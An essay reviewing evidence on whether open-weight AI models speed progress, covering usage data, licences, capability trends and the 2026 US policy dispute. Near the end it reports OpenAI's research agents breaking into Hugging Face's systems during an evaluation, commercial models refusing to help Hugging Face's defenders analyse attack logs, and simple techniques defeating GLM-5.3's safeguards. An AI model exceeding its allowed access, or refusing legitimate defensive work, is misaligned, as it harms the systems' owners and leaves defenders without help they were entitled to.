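Groups such as lmstudio-community and mlx-community now act as intermediaries between the original developers and ordinary users. They quantize new models or convert their format, then publish versions that run on a laptop. Longpre and colleagues attribute more than 22 percent of recent downloads to three such groups. Such intermediaries were probably essential to the spread of large Chinese models. The average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million, so most people still used models that fit on modest hardware.

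In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. From 52,518 posts between March 2023 and January 2025, they selected roughly 130 of the most discussed and sorted the arguments in them by theme.

Members liked open models because their data stayed private and because no company could change or withdraw a model they relied on. Some wanted to avoid commercial models' refusals, or just to experiment. They complained that the software was confusing and that closed models performed better, particularly in languages other than English. A few insisted that a model released without its training data is not open, but others cared only whether they could use it.

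The forum probably contributed most to collective progress through work that wasn't tied to a single model. Members built and shared datasets, tests and programs for running models, much as Gerganov had done with llama.cpp. When a company released a model with an unfamiliar design, volunteers had to fix these programs before anyone could run it. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend that developers make new models work with the common tools at release, which would leave volunteers more time for new work. The study can't show how common these contributions are, because it sampled the busiest discussions and a single researcher classified them. It also ends only days after R1's release.

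### Who uses open models, and who pays

Downloads say little about how much work a model does afterwards. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, used records from OpenRouter, a service that passes programmers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens and received about 96 percent of the revenue. The two figures fit together if closed models cost six times as much per token, which was Nagle and Yue's estimate:

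$$\frac{80 \times 6}{80 \times 6 + 20 \times 1} = 0.96.$$

Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* gives average prices of $1.86 and $0.23 per million tokens from the same research, a ratio closer to eight.

Nagle and Yue found that many customers paid for a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on standard tests. They calculate that if all of these customers had switched, users across the whole market would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. They extrapolated this rough figure from a service with less than 1 percent of the market. Their calculation also depends on test scores capturing everything customers care about, but a company may have good reasons to pay for reliability or to avoid rebuilding its software. Any savings would be a gain from wider and cheaper use. Nagle and Yue say they did not measure knowledge spillovers or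 the value of open models as a base for fine-tuning, and they think both could be larger than the savings.

A year later, the token figures had reversed. Mozilla reported that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. In the week to 22 November, Chinese models led American ones for the thirtieth week in a row, and six of the top nine models were Chinese (Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026)). DeepSeek models held the top two places.

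Spending changed much less. The Chinese version of that report, *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026), adds that non-Chinese models still received most of the money spent on OpenRouter. In coding, the platform's largest listed use, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received 22 percent of spending and the leading DeepSeek model received 5 percent.

Vercel, which runs a similar service for companies that build websites and apps, saw the same pattern. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29 percent of the service's tokens in June 2026 but accounted for less than 4 percent of the spending. They were therefore roughly a tenth as expensive per token as the other models. Their share of tokens had reached 62 percent by 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

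The most likely explanation is that customers send large amounts of routine work to cheap open models and pay more for closed ones for difficult tasks. Token counts would then overstate the importance of open models, while spending would understate it because the low price is much of the benefit.

None of these services represents the whole market. People choose OpenRouter because it makes switching between models easy, so Nagle expects its users to be more willing than average to try an open one. Longpre and colleagues distrust its figures because customers have less need of OpenRouter for a model they can buy directly from its developer. Neither OpenRouter nor Vercel can record the use of models that run on a company's own computers, so their figures leave out some of the heaviest users of open weights. Volumes are also erratic. In early December, the leading DeepSeek model's weekly total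 on OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* fell by 28 percent.

In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 percent of those who used AI models used open ones and 71 percent used closed ones, with half using both. But open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach a finished product, which Mozilla attributes to immature tools.

### Which way knowledge flows

GRPO, the method behind R1, is DeepSeek's simplified version of PPO, which an American company had openly published. Meta's researchers in the United States used GRPO within weeks. Nvidia later trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with a method that a Chinese company had published in October 2025. This exchange went in both directions and depended much more on papers than on weights.

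It is harder to say how much Chinese developers learn from closed American models. American officials and companies have accused them of distilling these models without permission. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an analysis from September 2026, calls the accusations unsubstantiated. The accusers mostly rely on terms of service, which often forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs, because it is doubtful whether copyright protects a model's answers or weights. The best evidence would be the American companies' records of who asked their models what, which outsiders can't inspect.

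In DeepSeek's paper on R1, Guo and colleagues write that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so it may have learned from them indirectly. They say they did not add such material on purpose. Any company that collects training text from the web now faces this problem, including American ones.

The admission affects how much credit R1's training deserves. Reinforcement learning can only reward a good solution if the model sometimes produces one, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model had seen plenty of worked reasoning. R1-Zero rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent by being rewarded for correct answers, without a teacher's solutions to learn from. But nobody has shown that the same training would work as well on a base model that had never seen text from OpenAI's systems.

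The open projects that followed R1 also used closed models for small tasks. One team kept 73 percent of R1's mathematics solutions when it checked them with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 25 percent when it used fixed rules. Another used Google's Gemini to extract the correct answers from contest problems. In these projects, the reasoning that the new models imitated came from R1.

There is little evidence of the opposite flow, from open publications into closed models. Closed developers very probably use whatever works in the open literature, since it is free, but they rarely say so. Pan found no detail about the reinforcement learning in the technical report for GPT-OSS, even though OpenAI released the model's weights. Closed companies certainly benefit from open software such as PyTorch, but we don't know whether GRPO or its successors improved GPT or Claude. This is a serious gap, because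 a method that only helped open models catch up would not have advanced the frontier.

A closed company can use what it learns from DeepSeek's papers and keep its own improvements private. The fourth step in the argument for openness, in which improvements become available to everyone, therefore does not hold for the companies with the most money to spend on research.

### Tighter licences in 2026

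Chinese companies have begun to limit what others may do with their largest models. RedMonk reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a more restrictive licence than that of its predecessor, K2. Alibaba released the full Qwen 3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, under a licence that restricts commercial use, and a version with 27 billion parameters under the permissive Apache licence.

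Some developers are retreating from open licences, probably for financial reasons. A company that gives away its weights has to compete with every other firm that hosts the same model, and those firms did not pay to train it. RedMonk suggests that this may explain the retreat, and describes the finances of DeepSeek and Moonshot as especially uncertain, despite a Chinese state AI investment fund of about 8 billion dollars. DeepSeek also raised its prices in August 2026, by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 for output, which Mozilla lists as the first such increase for an open model. Under a permissive licence, customers who dislike a new price can move to another host, but a licence that limits hosting removes that option.

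The limits matter more as models grow. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so most people can use it only through a hosting company. A small firm that adapts K3 for its customers may face the same hold-up problem as one that builds on Muse Spark Open.

A licence on weights does not stop anyone from using a method described in a paper, so methods can keep spreading as GRPO did, as long as companies keep publishing them. Companies already disclose less about their training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with publicly available training data accounted for 79 percent of downloads up to 2022 and about 40 percent in 2025.

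## Closed development and the pace of the frontier

The leading American developers began withholding their methods years before Chinese companies tightened their licences, yet progress at the frontier sped up. This is the best evidence against the claim that openness speeds up progress. If progress depended on sharing, it should have slowed when the companies with the best models stopped sharing.

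### The turn to secrecy

When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world, according to Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026). It released GPT-1, its first language model, with code and weights. It released GPT-2 in stages, starting with a weaker version, because it worried that people would use a stronger one for harm such as influence campaigns. From GPT-3 onwards, OpenAI and much of the industry kept both weights and training procedures secret. Some observers noticed that this secrecy began at about the time the models became commercially valuable.

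Since then, even basic facts have come out piecemeal. In early 2025, the writer Ethan Mollick published an article about Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic then contacted him to say that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and had used less computing power than he had assumed, according to a correction quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. In November 2026, the evaluators at METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, describing it as "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

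That explanation partly supports the case for openness, since Anthropic evidently believes other developers would move faster if they knew what it knows. But sharing that knowledge could help rivals catch up without advancing the frontier.

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently made exceptions. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later stages of training. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's record on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) comments in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "labs rarely share this kind of data". Both men published the figures to help companies agree on limits to AI development. Competitors can learn from a loss curve how good a model is, but not how to build it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder,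 also revealed roughly how much computing power the company uses for training. He admitted that this put the company at a competitive disadvantage, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### Capability kept rising

Single tests are poor guides to long-run progress because new models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests of 179 models into one scale. They assumed that the score of model $m$ on test $b$ follows an S-shaped curve:

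$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big).$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. Because many models took several of the same tests, it is possible to estimate the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores, and then to compare two models that never took the same test.

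On this scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. When Ho and colleagues looked for a change in speed, their best fit was a rise from 0.35 units a year before April 2024 to 0.69 afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to the same month, using an index built with the same method.

The method found an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none. But METR's separate data on task length show a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024, so the frontier probably did speed up somewhat.

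Closed models led throughout this period. Ho and colleagues list OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models that set records after September 2024. Two years later, two closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, shared first place on Epoch's index, and two others, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, tied close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). AP (2026), citing METR's assessment, reported that Anthropic was by then developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

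Secrecy may even have helped to pay for progress at the frontier. A company that keeps its best model private can charge more for it and spend the money on the next one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at more than 65 billion dollars a year. Investors might not have financed such expensive models if competitors could have copied them on the day of release.

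However, we can't observe how fast an open industry with the same money would have moved, and there are signs that secrecy wasted some time. In a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer separates Epoch's data by company. The acceleration of 2024 appears only in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled in late 2025. The writer suggests that both changes came from large-scale training of reasoning models, which Anthropic reached a year later.

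If so, one of the richest laboratories in the world took a year to get the full benefit of something its main rival already knew. But openness might not have saved the whole year. DeepSeek published a working method in January 2025, but Anthropic's progress did not accelerate until many months later. Much of the delay may have come from engineering that nobody can learn from a paper. The data for each company are sparse, and METR's assessment raises another possible cause of the acceleration, AI's growing help with research.

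### How far open models trail

Researchers measure the gap in time by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on it. The first closed model to score that high was Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. No open model had beaten Kimi by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

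| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so an average is more informative than the lag on a single date. Epoch AI's average is about four months, or eight points on its index, although the gap was only five points on 1 September 2026, according to Mozilla. Mozilla's own estimate from task lengths is similar, at 4.4 months.

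How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the best open model is at the level closed models reached six to seven months earlier in cybersecurity. Older estimates for general capability ranged from six to twelve months (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). The older and newer figures come from different tests, so they don't show that open models have been catching up. Cloutier and colleagues warn against using one fixed set of tests for all years, because each test reflects what mattered when it was written.

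All these figures measure the lag from the day a closed model went on sale. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

Open models have been following the frontier at a distance of a few months, and closed models may help keep them close. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which argues for regulation, predicts that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. If the prediction is right, unintended spillovers also run from closed development to open.

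A short lag also limits the effects of secrecy. If a company's discoveries reach its competitors within four months, hiding them benefits the company less, and harms everyone else less, than if it could keep them secret for years.

### How much came from better algorithms

If the frontier had advanced only because companies bought more chips, sharing ideas would hardly have mattered. Ho and colleagues therefore tried to separate better algorithms from more computing. They assumed that

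$$C = k \ln F + b,$$

where $F$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training, $k$ is the gain from using more of them, and $b$ is the quality of the training recipe, including the data.

To find $k$, they needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way with a known amount of computing. Only three families had enough data, and all were open: LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. The average was $k = 0.168$. At the frontier, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year. A developer with last year's recipe would therefore have needed

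$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

times as much computing to match a model trained with this year's. With no increase in computing at all, capability would still have risen by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half of the total.

The estimate is very uncertain because the three model families give different results. LLaMA implies a fivefold saving each year, Llama 2 a fourfold one and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no saving to a fiftyfold saving. The gain at fixed computing could be between 0.1 and 0.5 units a year.

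Anthropic's figures make a large role for algorithms more believable. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, Meta's Llama 3.1 took about

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

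operations in 2024. Many of the 2026 Claude models therefore used less than three times as much computing as a model they far surpass. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong thread, suggests that the strongest ones probably used more.

In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The difference came largely from reinforcement learning. These comparisons are rough because the index results come from different test settings.

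Both sides can cite these findings. Ideas mattered a great deal, so sharing them could have mattered too. But large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, probably the most important of these ideas, first appeared in a strong model from OpenAI, which did not explain it. Ho and colleagues' estimate does not separate ideas that a company developed in private from ideas it read in a paper.

Limited computing also restricts what outsiders can contribute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a design that saves roughly 10 percent of the computing at $10^{20}$ operations cuts the requirement to a quarter at $10^{25}$. A university group testing it on a small budget might reasonably discard it. Even if every company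 published everything, only the few with enough chips could find or confirm improvements of this kind.

### What closed developers took from open work

Defenders of openness reply that closed laboratories relied on open work. The T in GPT stands for transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and every leading language model since has built on it. OpenAI did its research with PyTorch. Without a published design and shared tools, each company would have had to develop its own, and the closed models of the 2020s would very probably have come later.

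It is harder to show that closed developers rely on recent open work. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many techniques that DeepSeek and Moonshot have published. One is a fine-grained "mixture of experts", which divides parts of a network into 256 sections and uses only eight of them, plus one that is always on, for each token. This lets the model store a lot of knowledge without doing all the arithmetic for every token. But a list of publications doesn't show which methods closed laboratories adopted.

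The reply is therefore convincing about papers and libraries, but much less so about weights. A closed laboratory with a better model of its own has little use for Llama's parameters. The clearest examples also date from before companies became more secretive. Companies may have been relying partly on previously published ideas while adding new ones more slowly. If so, secrecy would slow progress later.

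### A model of how records fall

*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect openness to speed up a field. The study covers 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine areas, including superconductors, protein structures, Formula 1 racing and AI. In all nine, most attempts fell in long stretches without a new record, and new records came in clusters.

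In their explanation, every solution is a collection of parts, each with a score. An innovator can try to beat the record in two ways.

1. A radical attempt replaces every part at random. It ignores the existing solution and rarely succeeds once the record is high.
2. An incremental attempt keeps the current best solution and changes one part. When a change helps, it sets a record, and innovators move on to the next part, which may have plenty of room for improvement. One success therefore tends to lead to more.

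If a fraction $p_i$ of attempts is incremental, the expected number of records after $n$ attempts grows roughly as

$$S_n \sim p_i\,\frac{n}{\ln n} + (1-p_i)\ln n.$$

For 1,000 attempts, $n/\ln n$ is about 145 and $\ln n$ is about 7. Taken at face value, the formula gives about 34 records if a fifth of the attempts are incremental and 90 if three fifths are.

Openness matters because nobody can make a small change to a solution they can't see. If the leader keeps its solution secret, everyone else must improve an inferior one or try something completely new. Yin and Wang therefore predict that, all else equal, open systems will set records faster. They also predict that a secretive leader's advantage will grow. The record holder's chance of setting another record should halve between the 100th attempt and the 10,000th, while everyone else's should fall a hundredfold. Data-science contests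 with secret entries roughly fit this pattern.

They tested the main prediction on 19 programming contests. In the early contests, everyone could immediately see and copy the leading entries. In later ones, the organisers hid all entries for the first two days and then revealed them. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as closed phases of the same length.

This is direct evidence that access to the best solution speeds up small improvements, but it counts records without measuring their size, so ten tiny changes to a visible program count for more than one large advance made in private. In the later contests, two days of hidden work also became available at once when the open phase began, which could have caused an unusual burst of improvements. The comparison with the earlier contests avoids that problem, but the puzzles were different and the people may have been too.

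AI companies also face different incentives from people who enter programming contests. A contest entry takes its author some time, and the contest's rules set when others can see it. A new frontier model is far more expensive, and its developer can keep it private or decide not to build it. Yin and Wang include AI among their nine areas but did not test whether openness made AI records come faster.

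### Five teams, together or apart

The phrase "all else equal" carries a lot of weight in that prediction. The following example has invented numbers and is not from Yin and Wang's paper. Suppose five teams each have a 20 percent chance of taking one step forward in any month. When they share, everyone starts the next month from the same point. Two successes in the same month count as one step, because the teams have probably found the same thing. The expected total after 30 months is

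$$30 \times (1 - 0.8^5) \approx 20.$$

If the teams work apart, each averages six steps, and the luckiest of the five averages between eight and nine.

| Arrangement | Monthly chance for each team | Steps by the leading team in 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| All five share | 20% | 20.2 |
| All five work apart | 20% | 8.6 |
| Four share, and the fifth uses their work but hides its own | 20% | 20.2 |
| All five share, with less reason to try | 5% | 6.8 |

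Sharing more than doubles the pace in the first row. The advantage shrinks if teams invest less because rivals will get their results for free. But secrecy would be faster only if this cut each team's monthly chance by two thirds, to below about 6.5 percent.

The result also depends on whether the teams can use each other's steps. If only half of the others' steps fit a team's own system, the average team makes about 14 steps instead of 20. If none fit, sharing doesn't help. Code that runs on a common library is likely to fit, but changes to one model's weights usually don't fit a different model.

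The third row is closest to the situation that defenders of openness describe. The secretive team leads throughout and the other four reach only 17.7 steps, yet the frontier moves as fast as it would with full sharing, because the leader uses everyone's work. The lead that closed models hold is therefore compatible with a large contribution from open research. The arrangement is fragile, however. If a second team starts hiding its work, it makes no more steps than before, but the first team's average also falls to 17.7, and slowing a rival can be reason enough to hide work in a race.

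### What bond investors seem to expect

Björkegren looked for evidence in the interest rates on long-term government bonds. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in the future or to die before they can spend the money. Either belief should make them less willing to lend, which raises interest rates. But Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had earlier found that long-term rates fell around the release of major AI models, nearly all of them closed.

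Björkegren repeated the analysis with 24 closed and 23 open releases from late 2022 to 2025. He measured how much bond yields (the returns investors get on bonds) changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it, relative to their usual trend. The yield on 30-year US government bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. For all releases combined, the effect was close to zero.

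The difference between open and closed releases is statistically solid and held up in most of Björkegren's checks, including leaving out individual releases and comparing the results with randomly chosen dates. The rise after open releases is less certain on its own. Björkegren also checked whether some other trait of open models might be the real cause. He found no consistent difference between strong and weak models, between those near the frontier and those far behind it, or between Chinese open models and others.

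The releases came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Forty-seven windows of 31 trading days total 1,457 days, roughly twice the number in the whole period. Björkegren's method allows for overlaps by assuming that the effects of different releases add up. It also assumes that companies did not happen to time open and closed releases around different kinds of economic news.

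If the pattern is real, investors seem to think it matters economically whether an advance is open, but they may not expect open releases to speed up AI. Yields could rise because many ordinary firms borrow money to build systems with a free model, which would be a gain from wider use. Part of the movement reflects inflation, since the response was weaker for inflation-protected bonds. Investors might also expect faster growth or a greater risk of catastrophe after an open release, and both would push yields in the same direction.

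## The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

In July 2026, the comparison between open-source software and open models became part of a dispute over American policy. Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a far lower price, and the Trump administration was considering ways to keep American companies from using Chinese models. On 24 July, Nvidia and 24 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter defending open-weight models.

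### From open-source software to open weights

The signatories recall that early open-source programmers rejected the belief that software would advance only under tight company control, and that later engineers built on what those programmers shared. The signatories write that the United States "now faces a similar choice" with AI.

Most of the benefits the signatories describe come from wider use. A university or small firm can build on a model it could not have trained, customers avoid depending on one supplier, and competition lowers prices. They ask the government to fund computing and shared datasets, to avoid "premature restrictions", and not to treat all distillation as theft. They say that competition also spurs innovation, but they rely on the precedent and give no evidence that earlier model releases sped up the field.

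The open-source precedent fits least well on security. The signatories argue that open-source software has shown that transparency can be safer than secrecy. But a programmer who finds a fault in source code can usually point to the faulty lines and correct them, and nobody can read a model's weights that way. Steen-James of the Open Source Initiative points out that weights alone give users only some of the freedoms of open source. She credits the full set of freedoms with creating an open-source ecosystem worth $8.8 trillion to its users. The signatories use that success to defend releases that give users fewer freedoms.

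Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, Hugging Face distributes open models, and Meta and Mistral develop them. The number of organisations that signed Nvidia's letter later grew to about 270, including DoorDash and SpaceX. DoorDash sends some internal tasks to Kimi, and SpaceX owns the maker of Cursor, a coding tool whose model was built on a version of Kimi, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

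Google and OpenAI, which sell access to closed models, also signed the letter after initially staying out. Days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as warning policymakers about powerful open models. OpenAI may have given up little by signing, because the letter opposes prohibition but does not specify which lesser restrictions would be "premature".

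### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply denying that the company had ever sought a ban. Anthropic considers open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in some uses and give customers more control.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could keep its most dangerous model secret, so a ban on open weights would not help. He also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights may add to this danger, because nobody can monitor a downloaded model or take it back. But the only users the proposed ban would have affected are law-abiding American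 companies, which are unlikely to carry out such attacks.

Amodei instead proposed keeping advanced chips out of China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the signatories' claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology, where developing and distributing a defence can take years.

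Anthropic also has a commercial interest. Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, though he said this had never been his goal. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The limits on chips and distillation would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Mandatory testing would burden Anthropic too, but a rich company can afford it more easily than a small one. This is presumably why Amodei would exempt less capable models.

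By this point the two sides disagreed less about bans than about the burden of proof. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants developers to test for harm before release. Developers cannot recall weights, so waiting for proof is less reasonable than it would be for a faulty product that a company can withdraw. But each month of delay for testing also keeps the model from researchers and defenders.

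### GLM-5.3 as a test case

In August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong cybersecurity skills. It held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards and meanwhile gave selected security partners controlled access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an analysis Anthropic published on 29 September, found that GLM-5.3 could carry out complex attacks on software by itself, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had at first given Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software, whereas GLM-5.3 was available to everyone. In simulated tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent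 of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what attackers could do, but acknowledged that defenders could benefit too.

The comparison comes from a competitor, although a US government testing centre had also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in this field. Nathan Lambert observed that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). This is weak evidence of safety, because the model had been out for little more than a month and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. Reassuring tests can also go out of date quickly. In July, the month before GLM-5.3 was released, American and British government testers found that Kimi K3 could not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models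 averaged 20 with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

An incident that July gives some support to the signatories' claim about defenders. OpenAI's research agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, and Hugging Face's security team wanted AI help with more than 17,000 recorded events. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, and that the team finished the work with GLM-5.2 running on its own machines. Commey suggests that closed developers could instead offer an emergency service to identified responders, which would preserve AI help for defenders without a public release.

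### What Washington did

The administration considered several restrictions and imposed few of them. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In July officials discussed public warnings about security and limits on government purchasing, which *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes as ways to discourage Chinese models without banning them.

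On 4 August the White House showed leading companies a plan for voluntary testing of powerful models before release. The plan covered closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities and exempted American open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American press reports, adds that officials might review open models later if their capabilities rose sharply.

Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not blacklisted any Chinese company for its open-weight models by mid-October. In November the government restricted remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026), which is close to one of Amodei's proposals. The same month, officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they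 use Chinese models, but AsiaOne could not establish whether the idea was gaining support.

The signatories largely got what they wanted. The reported reasons were relations with Beijing, a general dislike of regulation and fear of angering industry, so the precedent from software was probably not why.

A ban on Chinese models would clearly have hurt science, given how many researchers now use Qwen. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

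### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey's mathematical model separates the groups that the two sides tend to lump together. In it, a developer already has an AI model useful for both attack and defence. If the developer withholds it, others can still try to build, distil or steal a substitute, or buy access to one. Withholding therefore delays each group only for as long as that group needs to get a substitute.

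Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of success at every moment, however long it has already searched. If the rate for group $i$ is $\lambda_i$ a year, the chance that it still has no substitute after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda_i t}$. An open release gives everyone the model immediately, so the expected capability that it adds at time $t$ is

$$\Delta C_i(t) = q_i e^{-\lambda_i t},$$

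where $q_i$ is how useful the model is to that group. In the main example, $\lambda$ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Opportunistic attackers have few other routes, so their rate is close to zero. If the model is equally useful to all three groups, the results after one year are:

| Group | Chance of having a substitute without release | What release adds |
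|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | about 0% | about 100 points |

The main result is that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. For example, a spy agency may be able to steal a model while a small hospital has to wait. But this doesn't settle the argument for release, because release also equips many people who could not otherwise have attacked anyone, as the last row shows.

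Commey then compares four policies by adding up each one's benefits and subtracting its expected harm, giving later years less weight. He also subtracts a one-time penalty from open releases because nobody can reverse them. The last column comes from 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Score in the main example | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, public release later | −1.07 | 31% |
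| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
| Access only through the developer | −1.46 | 18% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% |

A head start for defenders works only if they install their protections before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate $\mu$ and the head start lasts $\tau$ years, the chance of this is

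$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

With Commey's value of 2.5 for $\mu$, a one-year head start succeeds 70 percent of the time, while the two-week delay that Z.ai chose would succeed about 9 percent of the time. These figures only illustrate the formula, because nobody has measured how fast either side moves.

The percentages in the table depend on the ranges of assumptions Commey chose, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. When he widened or narrowed those ranges, the share for developer-only access moved between 8 and 32 percent. The main example also assumes that safeguards on an open model deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse. If those safeguards fail as easily as GLM-5.3's did in Anthropic's tests, the true figure may be much lower, which would weaken the case for the policy that won most often.

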